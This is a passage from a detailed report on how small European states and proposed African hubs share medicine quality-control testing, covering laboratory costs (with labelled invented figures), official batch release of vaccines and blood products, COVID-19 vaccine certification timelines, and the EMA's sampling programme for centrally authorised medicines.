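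The fourth option is to hire a university or private laboratory. The British testing company LGC has run the UK's control laboratory for chemical tests under contract to the MHRA since 2001, and also runs the laboratory of the British Pharmacopoeia Commission. The two laboratories together have around 40 scientists. A private company can therefore run a control laboratory successfully when a public authority commits to the arrangement for many years and gives the laboratory an official role.

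An agency that buys occasional tests on the open market has less control. The laboratory may also work for the company whose medicine it is testing, or make medicines itself, as one Danish university laboratory does with radioactive drugs. The agency therefore has to check for conflicts of interest as well as quality. Private laboratories sometimes fail quality inspections. Malta's authority issued a statement of non-compliance to a quality control laboratory that tests medical cannabis products, according to *GMP non-Compliance Reports for two Cannabis Sites*.

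| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the result | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the test | The state, from taxes or fees | Its own agency | Its own agency |
| Contract with another control laboratory | The relying state | The relying state, if the contract says so | The relying state's agency |
| Use a result already produced | The state that ran the test | The state that ran the test, which shares it | Each agency, for its own market |
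| Use a university or private laboratory | The relying state | The relying state, if the contract says so | The relying state's agency |

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a technique costs a laboratory €200,000 a year to keep, plus €500 per sample. If the laboratory tests *n* samples a year, each costs 200,000/*n* + 500 euros, which is €10,500 at 20 samples a year. If 15 states of the same size sent their samples to one laboratory, it would test 300 a year at about €1,167 each.

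Suppose an outside laboratory charges €2,000 a sample, including shipping. The agency spends €500 on each sample it tests itself, so it saves €1,500 a sample. These savings cover the yearly fixed cost of €200,000 only if the agency tests at least 134 samples a year (200,000/1,500 = 133.3). An agency with 20 samples a year would spend €210,000 to test them itself, or €40,000 to send them out.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, which the next table changes one at a time. Its figures are also invented.

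| Assumption | Keeping the technique pays from |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 134 samples a year |
| The outside price rises to €3,000 | 81 |
| The outside price falls to €1,500 | 201 |
| The agency spends €10,000 a year on supervising the outside laboratory | 127 |
| Half of the €200,000 pays for staff and equipment that the laboratory would keep anyway | 67 |

An agency is most likely to be wrong about the last of these assumptions. If a chemist runs five techniques and the laboratory stops one, it still pays the chemist, so it saves little unless it cuts a post or gives the chemist other useful work. This helps explain why a small laboratory would keep liquid chromatography. Many medicines need it, so dropping one method that uses it saves only a few reference standards and some solvent.

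Sharing an instrument within a country, as Cyprus can, may also make a technique worth keeping. If food control contributed 100 samples and customs 40, the medicines agency's 20 would bring the total to 160, enough to justify keeping the technique under the original figures. This assumes that all three could use the same method, but often they could not. Each additional method would add to the fixed cost because it would need its own validation and reference standards.

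### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation does not account for time. In September 2018 a British control laboratory began testing samples of Rigvir, a Latvian cancer medicine made from a live virus called ECHO-7. Latvia's agency received the results only at the end of March 2019, according to The Baltic Times' *Distribution of Rigvir anti-cancer medicine suspended* (2019). The samples contained less virus than the authorised specification required, and the agency suspended distribution.

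The agency had ordered a routine test, so the six months do not show how fast the British laboratory could have worked in an emergency. Testing in Latvia might not have been faster, since the basic chemical methods that auditors later assessed there cannot measure a live virus. But the agency suspended distribution only after the results arrived, so patients could have received the medicine during those months.

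A small agency can estimate how much a faster result would have to be worth to justify keeping a technique in-house. In the invented example, keeping the technique for 20 samples costs €170,000 a year more than buying the tests. If an urgent case comes up every second year, a faster result would have to be worth €340,000 each time. For most suspect tablets this is hard to justify, because the agency can stop distribution as a precaution while it waits. Keeping the technique may be worth the money for a medicine with no substitute, where an unnecessary stop would also harm patients.

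The calculation also leaves out bargaining power. An outside laboratory with spare capacity gains from any price above its €500 running cost, and the agency with 20 samples saves money at any price below the €10,500 that each would cost in-house. The two sides have to agree on a price between these limits, and the invented €2,000 is only one possibility.

Once the agency has dismissed its analyst and sold the instrument, the specialist has the stronger bargaining position, because resuming the tests itself would require the agency to buy equipment, train staff and validate methods. If the specialist handles 300 samples a year, it would lose only 7% of its work if this customer left. A public laboratory may still charge no more than its costs, particularly if the customer belongs to the same network. An agency can protect itself by agreeing a price ceiling for several years, as in Malta's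 contract with the Czech institute, and by keeping a second laboratory in reserve.

The agency also needs someone who can question a result. Suppose a tablet must contain 95 to 105% of its declared dose, and an outside laboratory reports 94.2%. The European Pharmacopoeia's limits already allow for normal analytical error, so the agency cannot dismiss the shortfall as too small to matter. It should ask whether the laboratory repeated the test, used the current version of the company's method and prepared the reference solution correctly. Someone who has run similar tests will know which mistakes are likely, and will be harder to persuade when the company blames the laboratory.

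### What a relying state must still do itself

A state that relies on an outside laboratory has to choose its own samples, because the laboratory does not know what the state's patients use or complain about. The Estonian State Agency of Medicines looks for widely used medicines, fairly unstable active ingredients and similar preparations from different manufacturers. It takes most samples from wholesalers or pharmacies, and only occasionally from the companies that hold the authorisations. A company could choose a good batch, and its samples would not show what happened to the medicine in a hot van or a pharmacy storeroom.

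Someone in the state that relies on another's laboratory must also take the samples lawfully and keep them in good condition, because even a perfect test will give a misleading result if the medicine was damaged on the way. This person has to record the batch number, seal the package and control the temperature. Ideally, they also keep a second sample in case the company disputes the result.

A country also has to check packaging itself, since a foreign analyst may not be able to read the label. When the Danish Medicines Agency takes samples of medicines that several national agencies have authorised, it requests an extra sample so that its own staff can check the label during the analytical test. In 2025 it also examined eight centrally authorised medicines that traders had bought elsewhere in the EU to resell in Denmark. Two, from the same trader, had a tamper-proof seal that staff could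 remove without leaving a visible mark, a fault that another laboratory could have missed if it tested only the contents.

When the test report arrives, the agency has to establish which batch it covers, which method the laboratory used and which specification applied. It then has to decide what the result means for patients. In the Rigvir case, the test showed too little virus, but the Latvian agency had no information on how well the medicine worked at the lower dose when it had to decide whether to stop distribution.

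Several Latvian authorities then made decisions about Rigvir that the British laboratory could not make for them. Latvia's National Health Service removed it from the list of state-funded medicines. The Baltic Course reports that the medicines agency also suspended its registration, partly because the company had not updated its documentation. Patients, doctors and medical institutions asked to continue using the medicine, and the Health Inspectorate allowed one batch for melanoma patients already receiving it, a decision that depended on the patients' situation as much as on the chemistry.

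Recalls require a similar judgement. In Denmark a separate unit assesses how serious a defect is and whether a recall would endanger the supply of medicine. Malta's inspectorate investigated 519 rapid alerts and notices of manufacturing violations in 2023, five of which led to a recall in Malta. This work needs people with access to sales records and the legal power to act, even in a state that sends every laboratory test abroad.

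### The dispute over lost expertise

Critics of reliance can reasonably object that a state which stops testing will gradually lose the ability to judge anyone else's tests. Besides testing, the Latvian laboratory reviews test methods and their validation in companies' applications when the authorisation department asks. Estonia's medicines agency requires its laboratory to give other departments specialist advice (Ravimiamet, 2025). If the analysts leave, these departments lose in-house specialists they can consult.

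Danish experience partly supports this objection. In the 2025 case of the reference standard that would not fully dissolve, analysts discovered the company's mistake by trying to follow the method, and someone reading the validation report might easily have missed it. The Danish Medicines Agency considers it hugely important that its inspectors, assessors and laboratory staff work under the same roof. But other Danish results favour reliance. In 2025, as in 2023, most problems the agency's controls found concerned labels or documentation, and this time laboratory analysis of authorised products found no problems. A state can do most of this checking with trained readers and no instruments, although companies may be more careful because they know someone might test their products.

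Malta is a useful test of the objection because it has no control laboratory but led 50 completed assessments in 2023 on which other national agencies could base their own authorisations. Its assessors were evidently able to complete the procedures, but they may have missed problems that an experienced analyst would have caught. The Maltese authority's study of a possible laboratory suggests that it sees some value in having one.

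Supporters of specialisation reply that a small laboratory can justify its place in the network by offering one test that others need. A specialism like the Danish work on radiopharmaceuticals gives a small laboratory regular practice, contact with colleagues abroad and something to exchange for their help. Latvia's three reference standard studies were a smaller contribution of the same kind and used techniques that many laboratories have.

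Keeping one specialism preserves only some of the lost expertise. An excellent radiochemist may be unable to judge a cell-based potency assay, and a state that sends its ordinary tablets abroad still needs someone who understands chromatography. There is also too little work for every small state to specialise in every scarce kind of testing. In the invented example, a laboratory with 20 samples of its own would need 280 from other states to reach the pooled cost. If they sent only 80, each test would cost €2,500, more than the outside price. A government may also close a specialism that other states need, as Denmark's did.

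A small agency would therefore do better to protect its basic chemical techniques first, along with one or two people who can read a foreign report critically. These techniques share equipment and staff, and support the daily work of assessors and inspectors. The agency should add a specialism when other states have promised to send samples and help pay for it. It can maintain its knowledge of tests it has given up by sending staff to watch them done at the specialist's laboratory.

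### Regional hub laboratories in Africa

Harris and colleagues support an African proposal that would plan this division from the start. Under this hub-and-spoke model, one regional laboratory would test for several countries under a common agreement. The African Union wants the continent to produce 60% of the vaccines it needs by 2040, up from 1%, and a country that makes vaccines must be able to organise the official release of each batch. Many countries that plan to make vaccines lack the laboratories for this.

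By May 2023, only Egypt and South Africa had reached the World Health Organization's (WHO) maturity level 3 for regulating vaccine production, the minimum level that shows a national authority can oversee it properly. In a comparison of ten countries that did not include Egypt, South Africa had the only WHO-prequalified laboratory for testing vaccines. More laboratories were prequalified to test ordinary medicines: three in South Africa, two in Kenya, and one each in Ghana, Zimbabwe, Tanzania and Uganda.

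The hub would test a vaccine for the country that produced it, and that country's authority would use the result in its decision. Countries that later imported the vaccine could rely on the same result. Each regional bloc would have at least one accredited laboratory, which would choose its tests to match what local factories make and form partnerships with the producing countries. Harris and colleagues also want a neutral survey of existing capacity before anyone decides where to put the specialised centres.

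This differs from the European network, which mostly connected existing national laboratories. A European agency can weigh keeping a test against giving it up, whereas many African agencies would have to set up the test first. The case for sharing is therefore stronger in Africa, since each country that uses a hub avoids the expense of setting up the test itself. But a country that has never run the test also has less experience for judging the hub's results. Harris and colleagues call for continuous training and partnerships, which could help with this.

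Pooling vaccine tests may save less than the simple calculation suggests, because each manufacturer's product can need its own method transfer. Suppose the 300 pooled samples in the invented example came from five vaccines, and each vaccine after the first added €40,000 a year to the fixed cost. The cost per sample would rise from €1,167 to €1,700. A hub would save more on ordinary medicines, because one chromatograph can test hundreds of them.

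Some countries' laws may also prevent an authority from relying on a test done elsewhere, or make it difficult to move testing abroad. Governments may fear longer waits for results. Harris and colleagues expect good agreements to make testing quicker, but they were predicting how a network would perform before it existed, and they acknowledge that the existing laws, staff and funding could not support it. Two of the five authors work for the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, which fund health projects, and a third works for the African Union's development agency, so they know the plans well but are not independent.

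Under the proposal, an independent continental fund would pay for the network's buildings, daily operations, legal work and training. The fund could take money from many sources, including the countries themselves. If it paid the hub directly, the hub would have less power to demand a high price from a small country with no alternative. The countries would still need a rule for whose vaccine the hub tests first when two urgent batches arrive together.

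## Assigning vaccine and blood product batches to laboratories

A vaccine manufacturer asks a control laboratory to take on its product, and no European office decides which laboratory tests a batch. Once that laboratory has certified a batch, the other member states must accept the certificate. Specialisation depends on this obligation. If each state could insist on its own test, a manufacturer might have to set up its methods in a dozen or more laboratories, few of which would test enough batches to become very good at the work.

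### One batch, one test

Article 114 of Directive 2001/83/EC allows each member state to require official testing, but a state that does so must recognise a test that another member state has already done. Milne summarises this as "1 batch – 1 testing – 1 certificate".

The EDQM's *EU Administrative Procedure for Official Control Authority Batch Release* (2024) bars a second state from asking for the manufacturer's production protocol, because that would count as a renewed control. The company sends that state's authority a copy of the certificate and a form stating that it intends to sell the batch there. If the authority raises no objection within seven working days, the sale can go ahead. The state may still test the batch later as part of market surveillance, for example if it doubts the certificate, but it cannot hold up the batch while it does so.

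According to an older European Commission guideline (2016), written when two 1989 directives governed batch release, some laboratories still followed a national procedure for batches already released elsewhere, which the directives did not provide for. Germany still issues a national release notice for each batch, although, as Sediri-Schön and colleagues explain, German law obliges the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut to release a batch that another member state's authority has tested and found satisfactory. The manufacturer files an extra form in Germany, but the batch is not tested again.

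An exception applies to vaccines sold in the country that makes them. If that country requires batch release, its own laboratory normally does the testing, although the country may accept another state's certificate. Article 114 has no such exception for blood products. The exception probably helps laboratories in vaccine-producing countries to get steady work and so stay in practice.

Two countries outside the EU and EEA take part through agreements with the EU. According to the EDQM's *Human Biologicals (OCABR)*, Switzerland's agreement covers vaccines and blood products, and Israel's covers only vaccines. Canada and Australia exchange confidential information with the network, but they and the member states do not have to recognise each other's certificates.

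Laboratories can divide the work by stage of production as well as by product, because they can certify material before it becomes a finished medicine. Every blood product certificate includes a statement that a control laboratory has tested all the plasma pools in the batch for signs of viruses such as HIV and hepatitis B and C. The wording does not require the same laboratory to test the pools and the final product. Separate certificates exist for bulk oral polio vaccine, for some pneumococcal vaccine bulks and, since April 2024, for single components of a blood product.

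States that rely on a certificate still have some influence over the testing. A medicines agency, inspectorate or control laboratory can request additional tests if, for example, a manufacturer moves production to another site or its results become erratic. It must give its reasons to the whole network, and the laboratories that release the product then run the tests for a limited period.

### A market with restrictions

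A manufacturer may choose its laboratory, but the laboratory must agree to test the product and have the competence and capacity to do so. The manufacturer tells the authority in each country of sale which laboratories it intends to use. Some laboratories charge a fee, and the official 60-day limit for batch release starts only when the laboratory has received the protocol, the samples and any fee. The manufacturer therefore often pays the laboratory that judges its product, and it would benefit from choosing one that seldom rejects a batch.

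The network's rules limit this danger. Experts from several laboratories write a guideline for each type of product, listing the tests that every laboratory must do, so a company cannot look for a laboratory that leaves out the potency test. The company may not submit a batch to a second laboratory after the first has failed it. Each laboratory also enters its results in a shared database, normally within about a week.

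When a laboratory tests a batch at the same time as the manufacturer, the manufacturer may learn of a bad result early and withdraw the batch before the official procedure ends. This may not formally count as a failure, but the rules still require the laboratory to report the withdrawal to the network, so that the manufacturer cannot send the batch to another laboratory unnoticed.

A company that had used a lenient laboratory from the start would break none of these rules. The main protections against lenient testing are the network's audits and proficiency tests. Outsiders cannot easily check how well these work, because the laboratories' annual batch release reports are confidential and rejection rates cannot be compared.

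The EDQM uses its contact list to help match manufacturers with laboratories, but it cannot make any laboratory accept the work. A manufacturer that sells only a few batches a year of a vaccine requiring an expensive test method could have trouble finding a laboratory, since setting up the test takes about as much work for five batches as for 500.

### From first contact to method transfer

The EDQM recommends that manufacturers contact a laboratory at least a year before applying for authorisation. The network also watches for new products itself. The watch list presented at its annual meeting in Oslo in May 2025 contained six vaccines expected on the EU market and three existing vaccines with changes under review. Two officials from Taiwan's Food and Drug Administration attended the meeting and describe it in 鄧 and 侯 (2025), *赴挪威參加「歐洲總體官方藥品管制實驗室(OMCL)年會暨歐盟生物藥品批次放行(OCABR)網絡年會」*.

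Early contact is most likely to fail with companies new to Europe. In *Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release*, Milne and colleagues report that some manufacturers outside the usual European vaccine business were slow to make firm arrangements and very reluctant to share information. A laboratory notices the problem when it still has no test procedure or samples well into the assessment of the medicine.

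The EDQM advises companies to choose two laboratories, so that the product has a back-up. The choice is hardest when a test needs rare equipment. One meningitis vaccine, for example, must be tested for chemical groups called O-acetyls, which the manufacturer measures by nuclear magnetic resonance. In 2022 it transferred the method to the Italian control laboratory, which used it to test 70 batches in 2023 and 2024. The results were consistent, but the instrument is expensive to buy and maintain and needs experienced analysts. A breakdown could hold up the release of batches. Another laboratory that releases the same vaccine uses a different technique, so a company with two laboratories may not have two that can run the same test.

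The manufacturer then supplies its procedures, the reference material and the critical reagents, such as antibodies that the laboratory cannot buy elsewhere. Mistakes at this stage may take years to appear. According to 鄧 and 侯, one laboratory measured a vaccine's potency against a reference vaccine from the manufacturer. The manufacturer also supplied a decay factor to correct for the reference's expected loss of potency with age. In the second half of 2024, samples began to fail, and repeat tests did not reveal the cause.

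The laboratory found the likely explanation in its old results. Its own reference had not weakened as the manufacturer's had, perhaps because the laboratory opened a fresh vial for every test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sample is exactly as strong as the reference and the decay factor is 0.85. The reported potency is then 1.00 × 0.85 = 0.85. This is correct if the reference has lost 15% of its strength, but if the reference has not weakened, a good batch appears 15% too weak and may fail. The laboratory decided to calculate its own decay factor in future.

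Reference material can also run short. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut tests albumin, a blood protein, for an impurity that can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and the reference standard for this test is scarce. The European Pharmacopoeia's limit is 35 international units per millilitre. The institute found no more than 2.1 units per millilitre in any of about 480 batches from 2024, so it halved the highest concentration on its standard curve. This cut its use of the reference to between a half and a third of the previous amount. Any positive result in this screening test leads to a full measurement. The institute could justify the change because it had hundreds of results, which a laboratory testing a few batches a year would not have.

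### Verifying a validated method

A method transfer requires only verification because the manufacturer has already validated the test, showing that it measures the right property accurately and consistently over the whole range of results that matter. The company submits this evidence with its application, and the authorities' assessors review it. Repeating the validation would use up samples, reagents and months of work unnecessarily. The laboratory only has to check that its own analysts and instruments can get the same results.

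Milne applies the same reasoning to animal tests. If a manufacturer has validated a replacement for an animal test, the laboratory can adopt the replacement without repeating the animal test for comparison.

A laboratory that develops its own method must validate it. At the Oslo meeting, one laboratory described a potency test in which it gives mice a single dose of vaccine and measures their antibodies. The usual test compares several doses of the vaccine with several doses of a reference, so the new version needs fewer animals. The laboratory compared the two tests on different batches and provisionally set the pass limit at three standard deviations below the mean. If a batch fails, the laboratory repeats the test with several doses. The manufacturer still uses several doses and a different animal species, and has accepted that it and the laboratory judge the same product against different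 limits.

A successful transfer does not guarantee that two laboratories will continue to agree. In another case from the meeting, a laboratory's results for a bulk vaccine differed from the manufacturer's, and the gap began to widen in 2013. An investigation found that pipetting technique had a marked effect, although the change had seemed to coincide with production moving to another site. The vaccine was viscous, so some of it stuck to the pipette's plastic tip. The laboratory drew up more liquid than it needed and left the excess in the tip. A second laboratory wetted the tip first, and the manufacturer did neither.

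The manufacturer asked the laboratory to align its method with the company's. The laboratory refused because it had already shown that its method worked, and experts at the meeting supported keeping a proven method unchanged. That seems right, because a control laboratory that adjusts its technique whenever the company disagrees is no longer an independent check. But the known difference between the methods remains, so a batch near the limit could pass in one laboratory and fail in the other.

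Slower changes show up only when a laboratory tests the same control sample for years. Swissmedic, the Swiss agency, noticed that its protein measurements between 2018 and 2024 rose and fell with the seasons, possibly because of humidity in the laboratory. Swissmedic tests about 800 batches of immunoglobulin, another blood product, each year, and a laboratory testing 20 would have found the pattern much harder to see. In January 2025 it switched to a replacement method, which it had developed from a chromatography method published by the Italian laboratory.

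### Starting up and testing in parallel

The two laboratories chosen for a product can stagger their start, with one setting up the tests while the other follows the discussions. The first can then train the second. At least one laboratory should be ready when the medicine is authorised, and the second can avoid the first one's mistakes. But the second can also copy the first one's bad habits, and if it starts too late, the product has no real back-up. Milne recommends joint meetings between the company and both laboratories from the beginning, which should make these problems easier to notice.

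A second laboratory also helps to settle doubtful results. In late 2024, the Belgian laboratory Sciensano and the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut both noticed that a freeze-dried vaccine did not match the appearance described in its specification. The powder was sometimes yellowish instead of white to pale pink, and white particles appeared after mixing with water. If only one laboratory had seen the particles, the manufacturer could more easily have blamed the analyst. The manufacturer explained that they were fragments of the cells used to grow the vaccine and that its own studies had found no effect on quality or safety. It changed the specification in early 2025. Other experts who discussed the case at a meeting were not fully reassured, because earlier batches had looked different and the change suggested that production was not consistent.

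The manufacturer also forecasts how many batches it will submit each year and when. The laboratory uses this information to plan staff and reagents and to group several batches into one run, which takes much less work than testing them separately. Samples have to wait if the forecast is too low, while a forecast that is too high means the laboratory has trained analysts and bought materials for batches it never receives.

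Once regular production begins, the company usually sends samples to the laboratory when it starts its own quality control, so that both can test at the same time. When the company's protocol arrives, the laboratory only has to review it and compare the results. Milne and colleagues say that laboratories normally issue a certificate one to seven working days after receiving the complete protocol. It takes longer if a test has to be repeated or the company did not send samples early.

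One expert at the Oslo meeting described the timing less favourably. A draft of the EU's new medicines legislation would have cut the limit from 60 days to 30, with an extension to 60 that the laboratory would not have to justify, and the expert warned that the procedure often took more than 60 days already. The two accounts may partly cover different periods, since parallel testing can begin weeks before the protocol arrives. But if the expert was counting from the official starting point, the accounts cannot both describe the usual case.

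### The COVID-19 vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the laboratories had to go through the same steps much faster. In March 2020, the EDQM began to organise the laboratories and contact manufacturers, long before anyone knew which vaccines would work. By July it had sent known manufacturers a list of the laboratories competent in the techniques for each kind of vaccine. In November the network published guidelines for the first COVID-19 vaccines, before the EU had authorised any.

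Laboratories had only a few months, instead of the usual 12 to 18, between the first contact with a manufacturer and the first release, and in one case they prepared in four weeks. To save time, they adopted methods that the manufacturers had shown to work in principle but had not fully validated. This blurred the distinction between verifying and validating a test, and laboratories had to adapt when a manufacturer later changed a method. Some specifications changed only hours before authorisation. Milne and colleagues consider this justified in an emergency but would not make it normal practice.

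Eleven laboratories released vaccines of all kinds in 2021. Milne and colleagues show how many batches each one tested, but identify the laboratories only by letter. Milne's co-authors work at control laboratories in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria, which suggests that these five were closely involved but doesn't show which vaccines each one tested. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut has published its own account of its work on mRNA and adenovirus vaccines.

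The network asked each manufacturer to use more than one laboratory. At least one had to be ready when the product was authorised, and the others could finish preparing afterwards. Each batch still went to a single laboratory, so laboratories sharing a product tested different batches.

Money was an early constraint because governments had to pay for preparations without knowing whether a vaccine would succeed. New methods often needed new instruments, and staff had to learn to use them while infections and travel restrictions reduced staffing. Pipette tips, plates and cell growth medium ran short worldwide. Manufacturers used many production and testing sites, and laboratories had to arrange separate shipping routes for samples from new sites. The laboratories coped by hiring people where they could, working seven days a week and postponing less essential tasks.

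None of the official tests for COVID-19 vaccines used animals. An animal test takes about 60 days, while the laboratory alternatives take between a few hours and a week. If the laboratories had used animal tests, they could not have issued certificates within days of receiving the samples, even by working in shifts.

The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut and the manufacturers shared materials and methods so that the tests would be ready in time, according to Sediri-Schön and colleagues. Staff set up the new methods in alternating shifts alongside routine testing, and COVID-19 batches had priority as soon as they arrived. The institute gives 23 December 2020 as the date of the first release, a day later than the date Milne and colleagues give for the same vaccine, and neither explains the difference.

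The dates that Milne and colleagues collected for each vaccine are the best available evidence on whether the laboratories caused delays.

| Vaccine | Authorised in the EU | First protocol submitted | First batch released | Days from protocol to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comirnaty (BioNTech/Pfizer) | 21 December 2020 | 21 December 2020 | 22 December 2020 | 1 |
| Spikevax (Moderna) | 6 January 2021 | 6 January 2021 | 6 January 2021 | 0 |
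| Vaxzevria (AstraZeneca) | 29 January 2021 | 1 February 2021 | 1 February 2021 | 0 |
| Jcovden (Janssen) | 11 March 2021 | 8 April 2021 | 9 April 2021 | 1 |
| Nuvaxovid (Novavax) | 20 December 2021 | 20 February 2022 | 21 February 2022 | 1 |
| Valneva's inactivated vaccine | 24 June 2022 | 12 August 2022 | 16 August 2022 | 4 |

No first batch waited more than four days after the company submitted its protocol, and the four-day case included a weekend. The longer gaps, such as the two months for Nuvaxovid, came before the laboratory had the protocol. These dates strongly support the claim that official testing did not delay the first vaccines. But the authors work for the laboratories and the EDQM, and the dates would not show whether a company held back its protocol because it knew the laboratory was not ready.

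The tests also found faults. In one early batch, a laboratory found that some vials had potency below the specification while others passed. After an investigation, the authorities rejected part of the batch, and the manufacturer improved its own test and had the change written into the authorisation. The laboratories rejected only a small number of batches, but a single batch can contain millions of doses.

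### How many batches, and where they go

The laboratories released more than 1,600 batches of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021 and over 1,700 in 2022. The number fell to about 320 in 2023, according to the EDQM. The laboratories had only recently acquired the methods and equipment for testing these vaccines. COVID-19 vaccines made up less than 3% of the roughly 11,900 final batches the network assessed in 2023. More than half of the COVID-19 batches released up to July 2022 went to countries outside the EU and EEA, so the laboratories' workload depended more on where manufacturers produced the vaccine than on how many Europeans needed it.

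Vaccine testing is concentrated in a few laboratories. Writing as director of the EDQM in *Independent control contributes to ensuring vaccine quality*, Keitel reported that laboratories from 12 member states tested over 4,000 final batches of vaccine in 2018. In 2021, eleven laboratories handled the COVID-19 batches and about 3,600 others, an average of more than 470 each. The number varied widely between laboratories because they took on work according to their capacity and expertise.

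Figures presented at the Oslo meeting give partial information about individual laboratories. They cover different products and periods, so they cannot be used to rank the laboratories.

| Laboratory | Work | Batches | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmedic, Switzerland | Immunoglobulin products | About 800 | Each year |
| Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, Germany | Albumin impurity test | About 480 | 2024 |
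| Norwegian Medical Products Agency | Vaccines from five manufacturers | 174 | 2024 |
| Italian control laboratory | O-acetyl test on one vaccine | 70 | 2023 and 2024 together |

Norway's medicines agency has a fairly small laboratory, which specialises in some products and can rely on other states to test the rest. Its 22 staff share the laboratory with customs and test several kinds of vaccine, including those against tuberculosis, meningitis and rotavirus. In 2024 the agency also cleared 188 batches of vaccine and 343 of blood products for the Norwegian market. Under Article 114, it did not have to test a batch itself if another laboratory had already certified it.

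The number of batches is a rough measure of work and benefit. A vaccine against five diseases needs more tests than a simple one, and one batch may contain far more doses than another. In a pilot, laboratories in Austria, Spain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium were to count the doses in selected products they had released in 2024. All the laboratories then agreed to collect batch and dose figures for 2025 and for earlier years as far back as 2022. 鄧 and 侯 expect the results at the 2027 annual meeting. The figures will not show how many doses reached patients, because a manufacturer might not package and sell everything that a laboratory has released.

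## Sharing out the testing of medicines already on sale

The authorities choose which medicines already on sale to test, take the samples and find a laboratory. A company that sells tablets has no say in whether or by which laboratory they are tested, whereas a vaccine manufacturer can choose the laboratory that tests its batches. For centrally authorised products, the EMA draws up a list each year and the EDQM allocates the testing. Every product on the list gets a laboratory, but the list is short. For mutual recognition and decentralised products, each laboratory makes its own plan and enters it in a shared database. This database covers far more medicines, but nobody has to test one that no laboratory has picked.

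### The central list

The EMA prepares the list of medicines the year before they are tested. *Sampling and testing of CAPs* (EMA, 2024) describes the procedure the agency has used since October 2024. The EMA sends a draft list to the EDQM and an advisory group of control laboratories, and its scientific committees must adopt the list by July. The EMA then asks the companies for their specifications and test methods, and asks the rapporteurs, the committee members who led the assessment of each medicine, which tests they recommend. The laboratories do the tests the next year, and the EMA pays for them the year after, once it has reviewed the EDQM's financial and technical report.

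Until 2009 the EMA mostly tested medicines three years after their authorisation. The number of authorised medicines kept growing while the resources for testing hardly changed, so the agency began to choose medicines by risk, according to its *20 years of Sampling and Testing of Centrally Authorised Products*. It looks for medicines that are unstable or hard to make, that many patients take, or that have little margin between an effective and a harmful dose. It also considers problems found in earlier tests of similar products. It leaves out human vaccines and blood products because a laboratory has already tested those for batch release.

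Rapporteurs can also request a test before a medicine is authorised. They may name a laboratory in the request, and the EMA can help them find one.

### Choosing who samples and who tests

For each product on the list, the EDQM normally asks three countries to take samples. It considers their climates and how much of the medicine they buy, and tries to share the sampling work equally. Each country takes its packs from a single batch, so the programme usually covers three batches of a product. Inspectors should preferably collect the packs from a pharmacy, but they often need more than a pharmacy has, and most samples come from wholesalers or company warehouses. The inspector hands over a voucher, which obliges the company to replace the packs.

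Inspectors can take samples in a country that has no control laboratory. Malta, Iceland and Liechtenstein had none when the EMA reviewed the programme's first 20 years. A hot country is a good place to look for medicines damaged in storage, even if it cannot test them. According to the EDQM's *CAP Sampling & Testing Programme*, the countries send their samples to the EDQM, which allocates them to laboratories.

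Laboratories volunteer for the programme and are chosen for their competence, expertise and equipment, according to EMA's *Sampling and testing*. A chosen laboratory must complete a method transfer. It has 40 working days to test a chemical medicine and 65 (13 weeks) to test a biological one, with extensions in difficult cases. Setting up the tests for a new vaccine normally takes at least a year, so a laboratory could hardly meet the 13-week deadline for a complex product unless it already used the technique.

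One laboratory tests a chemical medicine or an insulin, and two test any other biological medicine. The programme first used a second laboratory to build confidence between members of the network, and kept it because biological methods are more complex and their results vary more. In human biological medicines, 18% of the properties tested raised a technical or regulatory issue, compared with 9% in chemical ones. The figure for veterinary immunological products was 25%, and laboratories reported that companies' written procedures for these were often not detailed enough.

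The second test uses scarce capacity. Of the 38 human medicines on the 2023 list, 17 were biological, including two insulins, and three of the six veterinary medicines were immunological. Under the usual rule, the 44 medicines needed 62 laboratory assignments. Testing each medicine in only one laboratory would have freed 18 assignments for other products.

The EMA noted in its review that the number of biological medicines tested had not risen since 1999, although many more were on the market. It put the network's capacity at 15 to 20 a year. The regular list for 2023 was still within that limit, with 20 including veterinary ones. Separate campaigns on biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological medicines, added a few more.

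### How evenly the central testing is spread

The EMA's review gives the number of "testing operations" for each country and year. An operation is one laboratory's test of one strength of one medicine. The last column below adds up the yearly figures, and both columns leave out special campaigns on generics.

| Country | Operations in 2017 | Operations from 1998 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6 | 150 |
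| France | 7 | 142 |
| Denmark | 4 | 84 |
| Sweden | 2 | 80 |
| Portugal | 3 | 77 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 75 |
| Italy | 1 | 31 |
| Czechia | 4 | 29 |
| Spain | 1 | 22 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 17 |
| Cyprus | 1 | 16 |
| Latvia | 2 | 14 |
| Estonia | 1 | 12 |

Over the 20 years, Germany and France carried out a quarter of the 1,172 operations. The totals for Czechia, Cyprus, Latvia and Estonia are low partly because these countries joined the EU only in 2004. In 2017, 14 of the 28 countries with a laboratory carried out exactly one operation each, probably because the programme tries to involve as many laboratories as possible. This keeps many laboratories taking part, but an analyst gets little practice from one test a year.

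The campaigns on generics concentrate the work much more. Two or three laboratories test all the centrally authorised generics of one active ingredient, using a common protocol. In 2017 the Czech and Finnish laboratories each carried out seven operations on meloxicam, an anti-inflammatory, and the German and Portuguese laboratories each carried out four on zoledronic acid, which strengthens bones. With these included, five countries did 58% of the year's testing.

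Each of the two campaigns led to a recall, while all the other testing in the programme's first 20 years led to only two others. In the zoledronic acid case, the laboratories found an unknown impurity, and the authorities then discovered that products were contaminating one another at the factory. Concentrated testing lets an analyst compare many versions of a medicine side by side, but two recalls are too few to prove that it finds more faults.

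### A shared database instead of a list

The scheme for mutual recognition and decentralised products is voluntary. Control laboratories share their sampling and testing plans and their results through a database launched in 2007, which only laboratories and health authorities can see. The laboratories met twice in 2023 to review the programme.

Suppose ten laboratories could test the same tablet, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so. On average, one laboratory will test it, but there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none will and about a 26% chance that two or more will. If the database lets laboratories see each other's plans, they can avoid most of the duplication. It does less to prevent the tablet from going untested, because a laboratory can see that nobody has tested it and still prefer another product.

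### One tablet in ten countries

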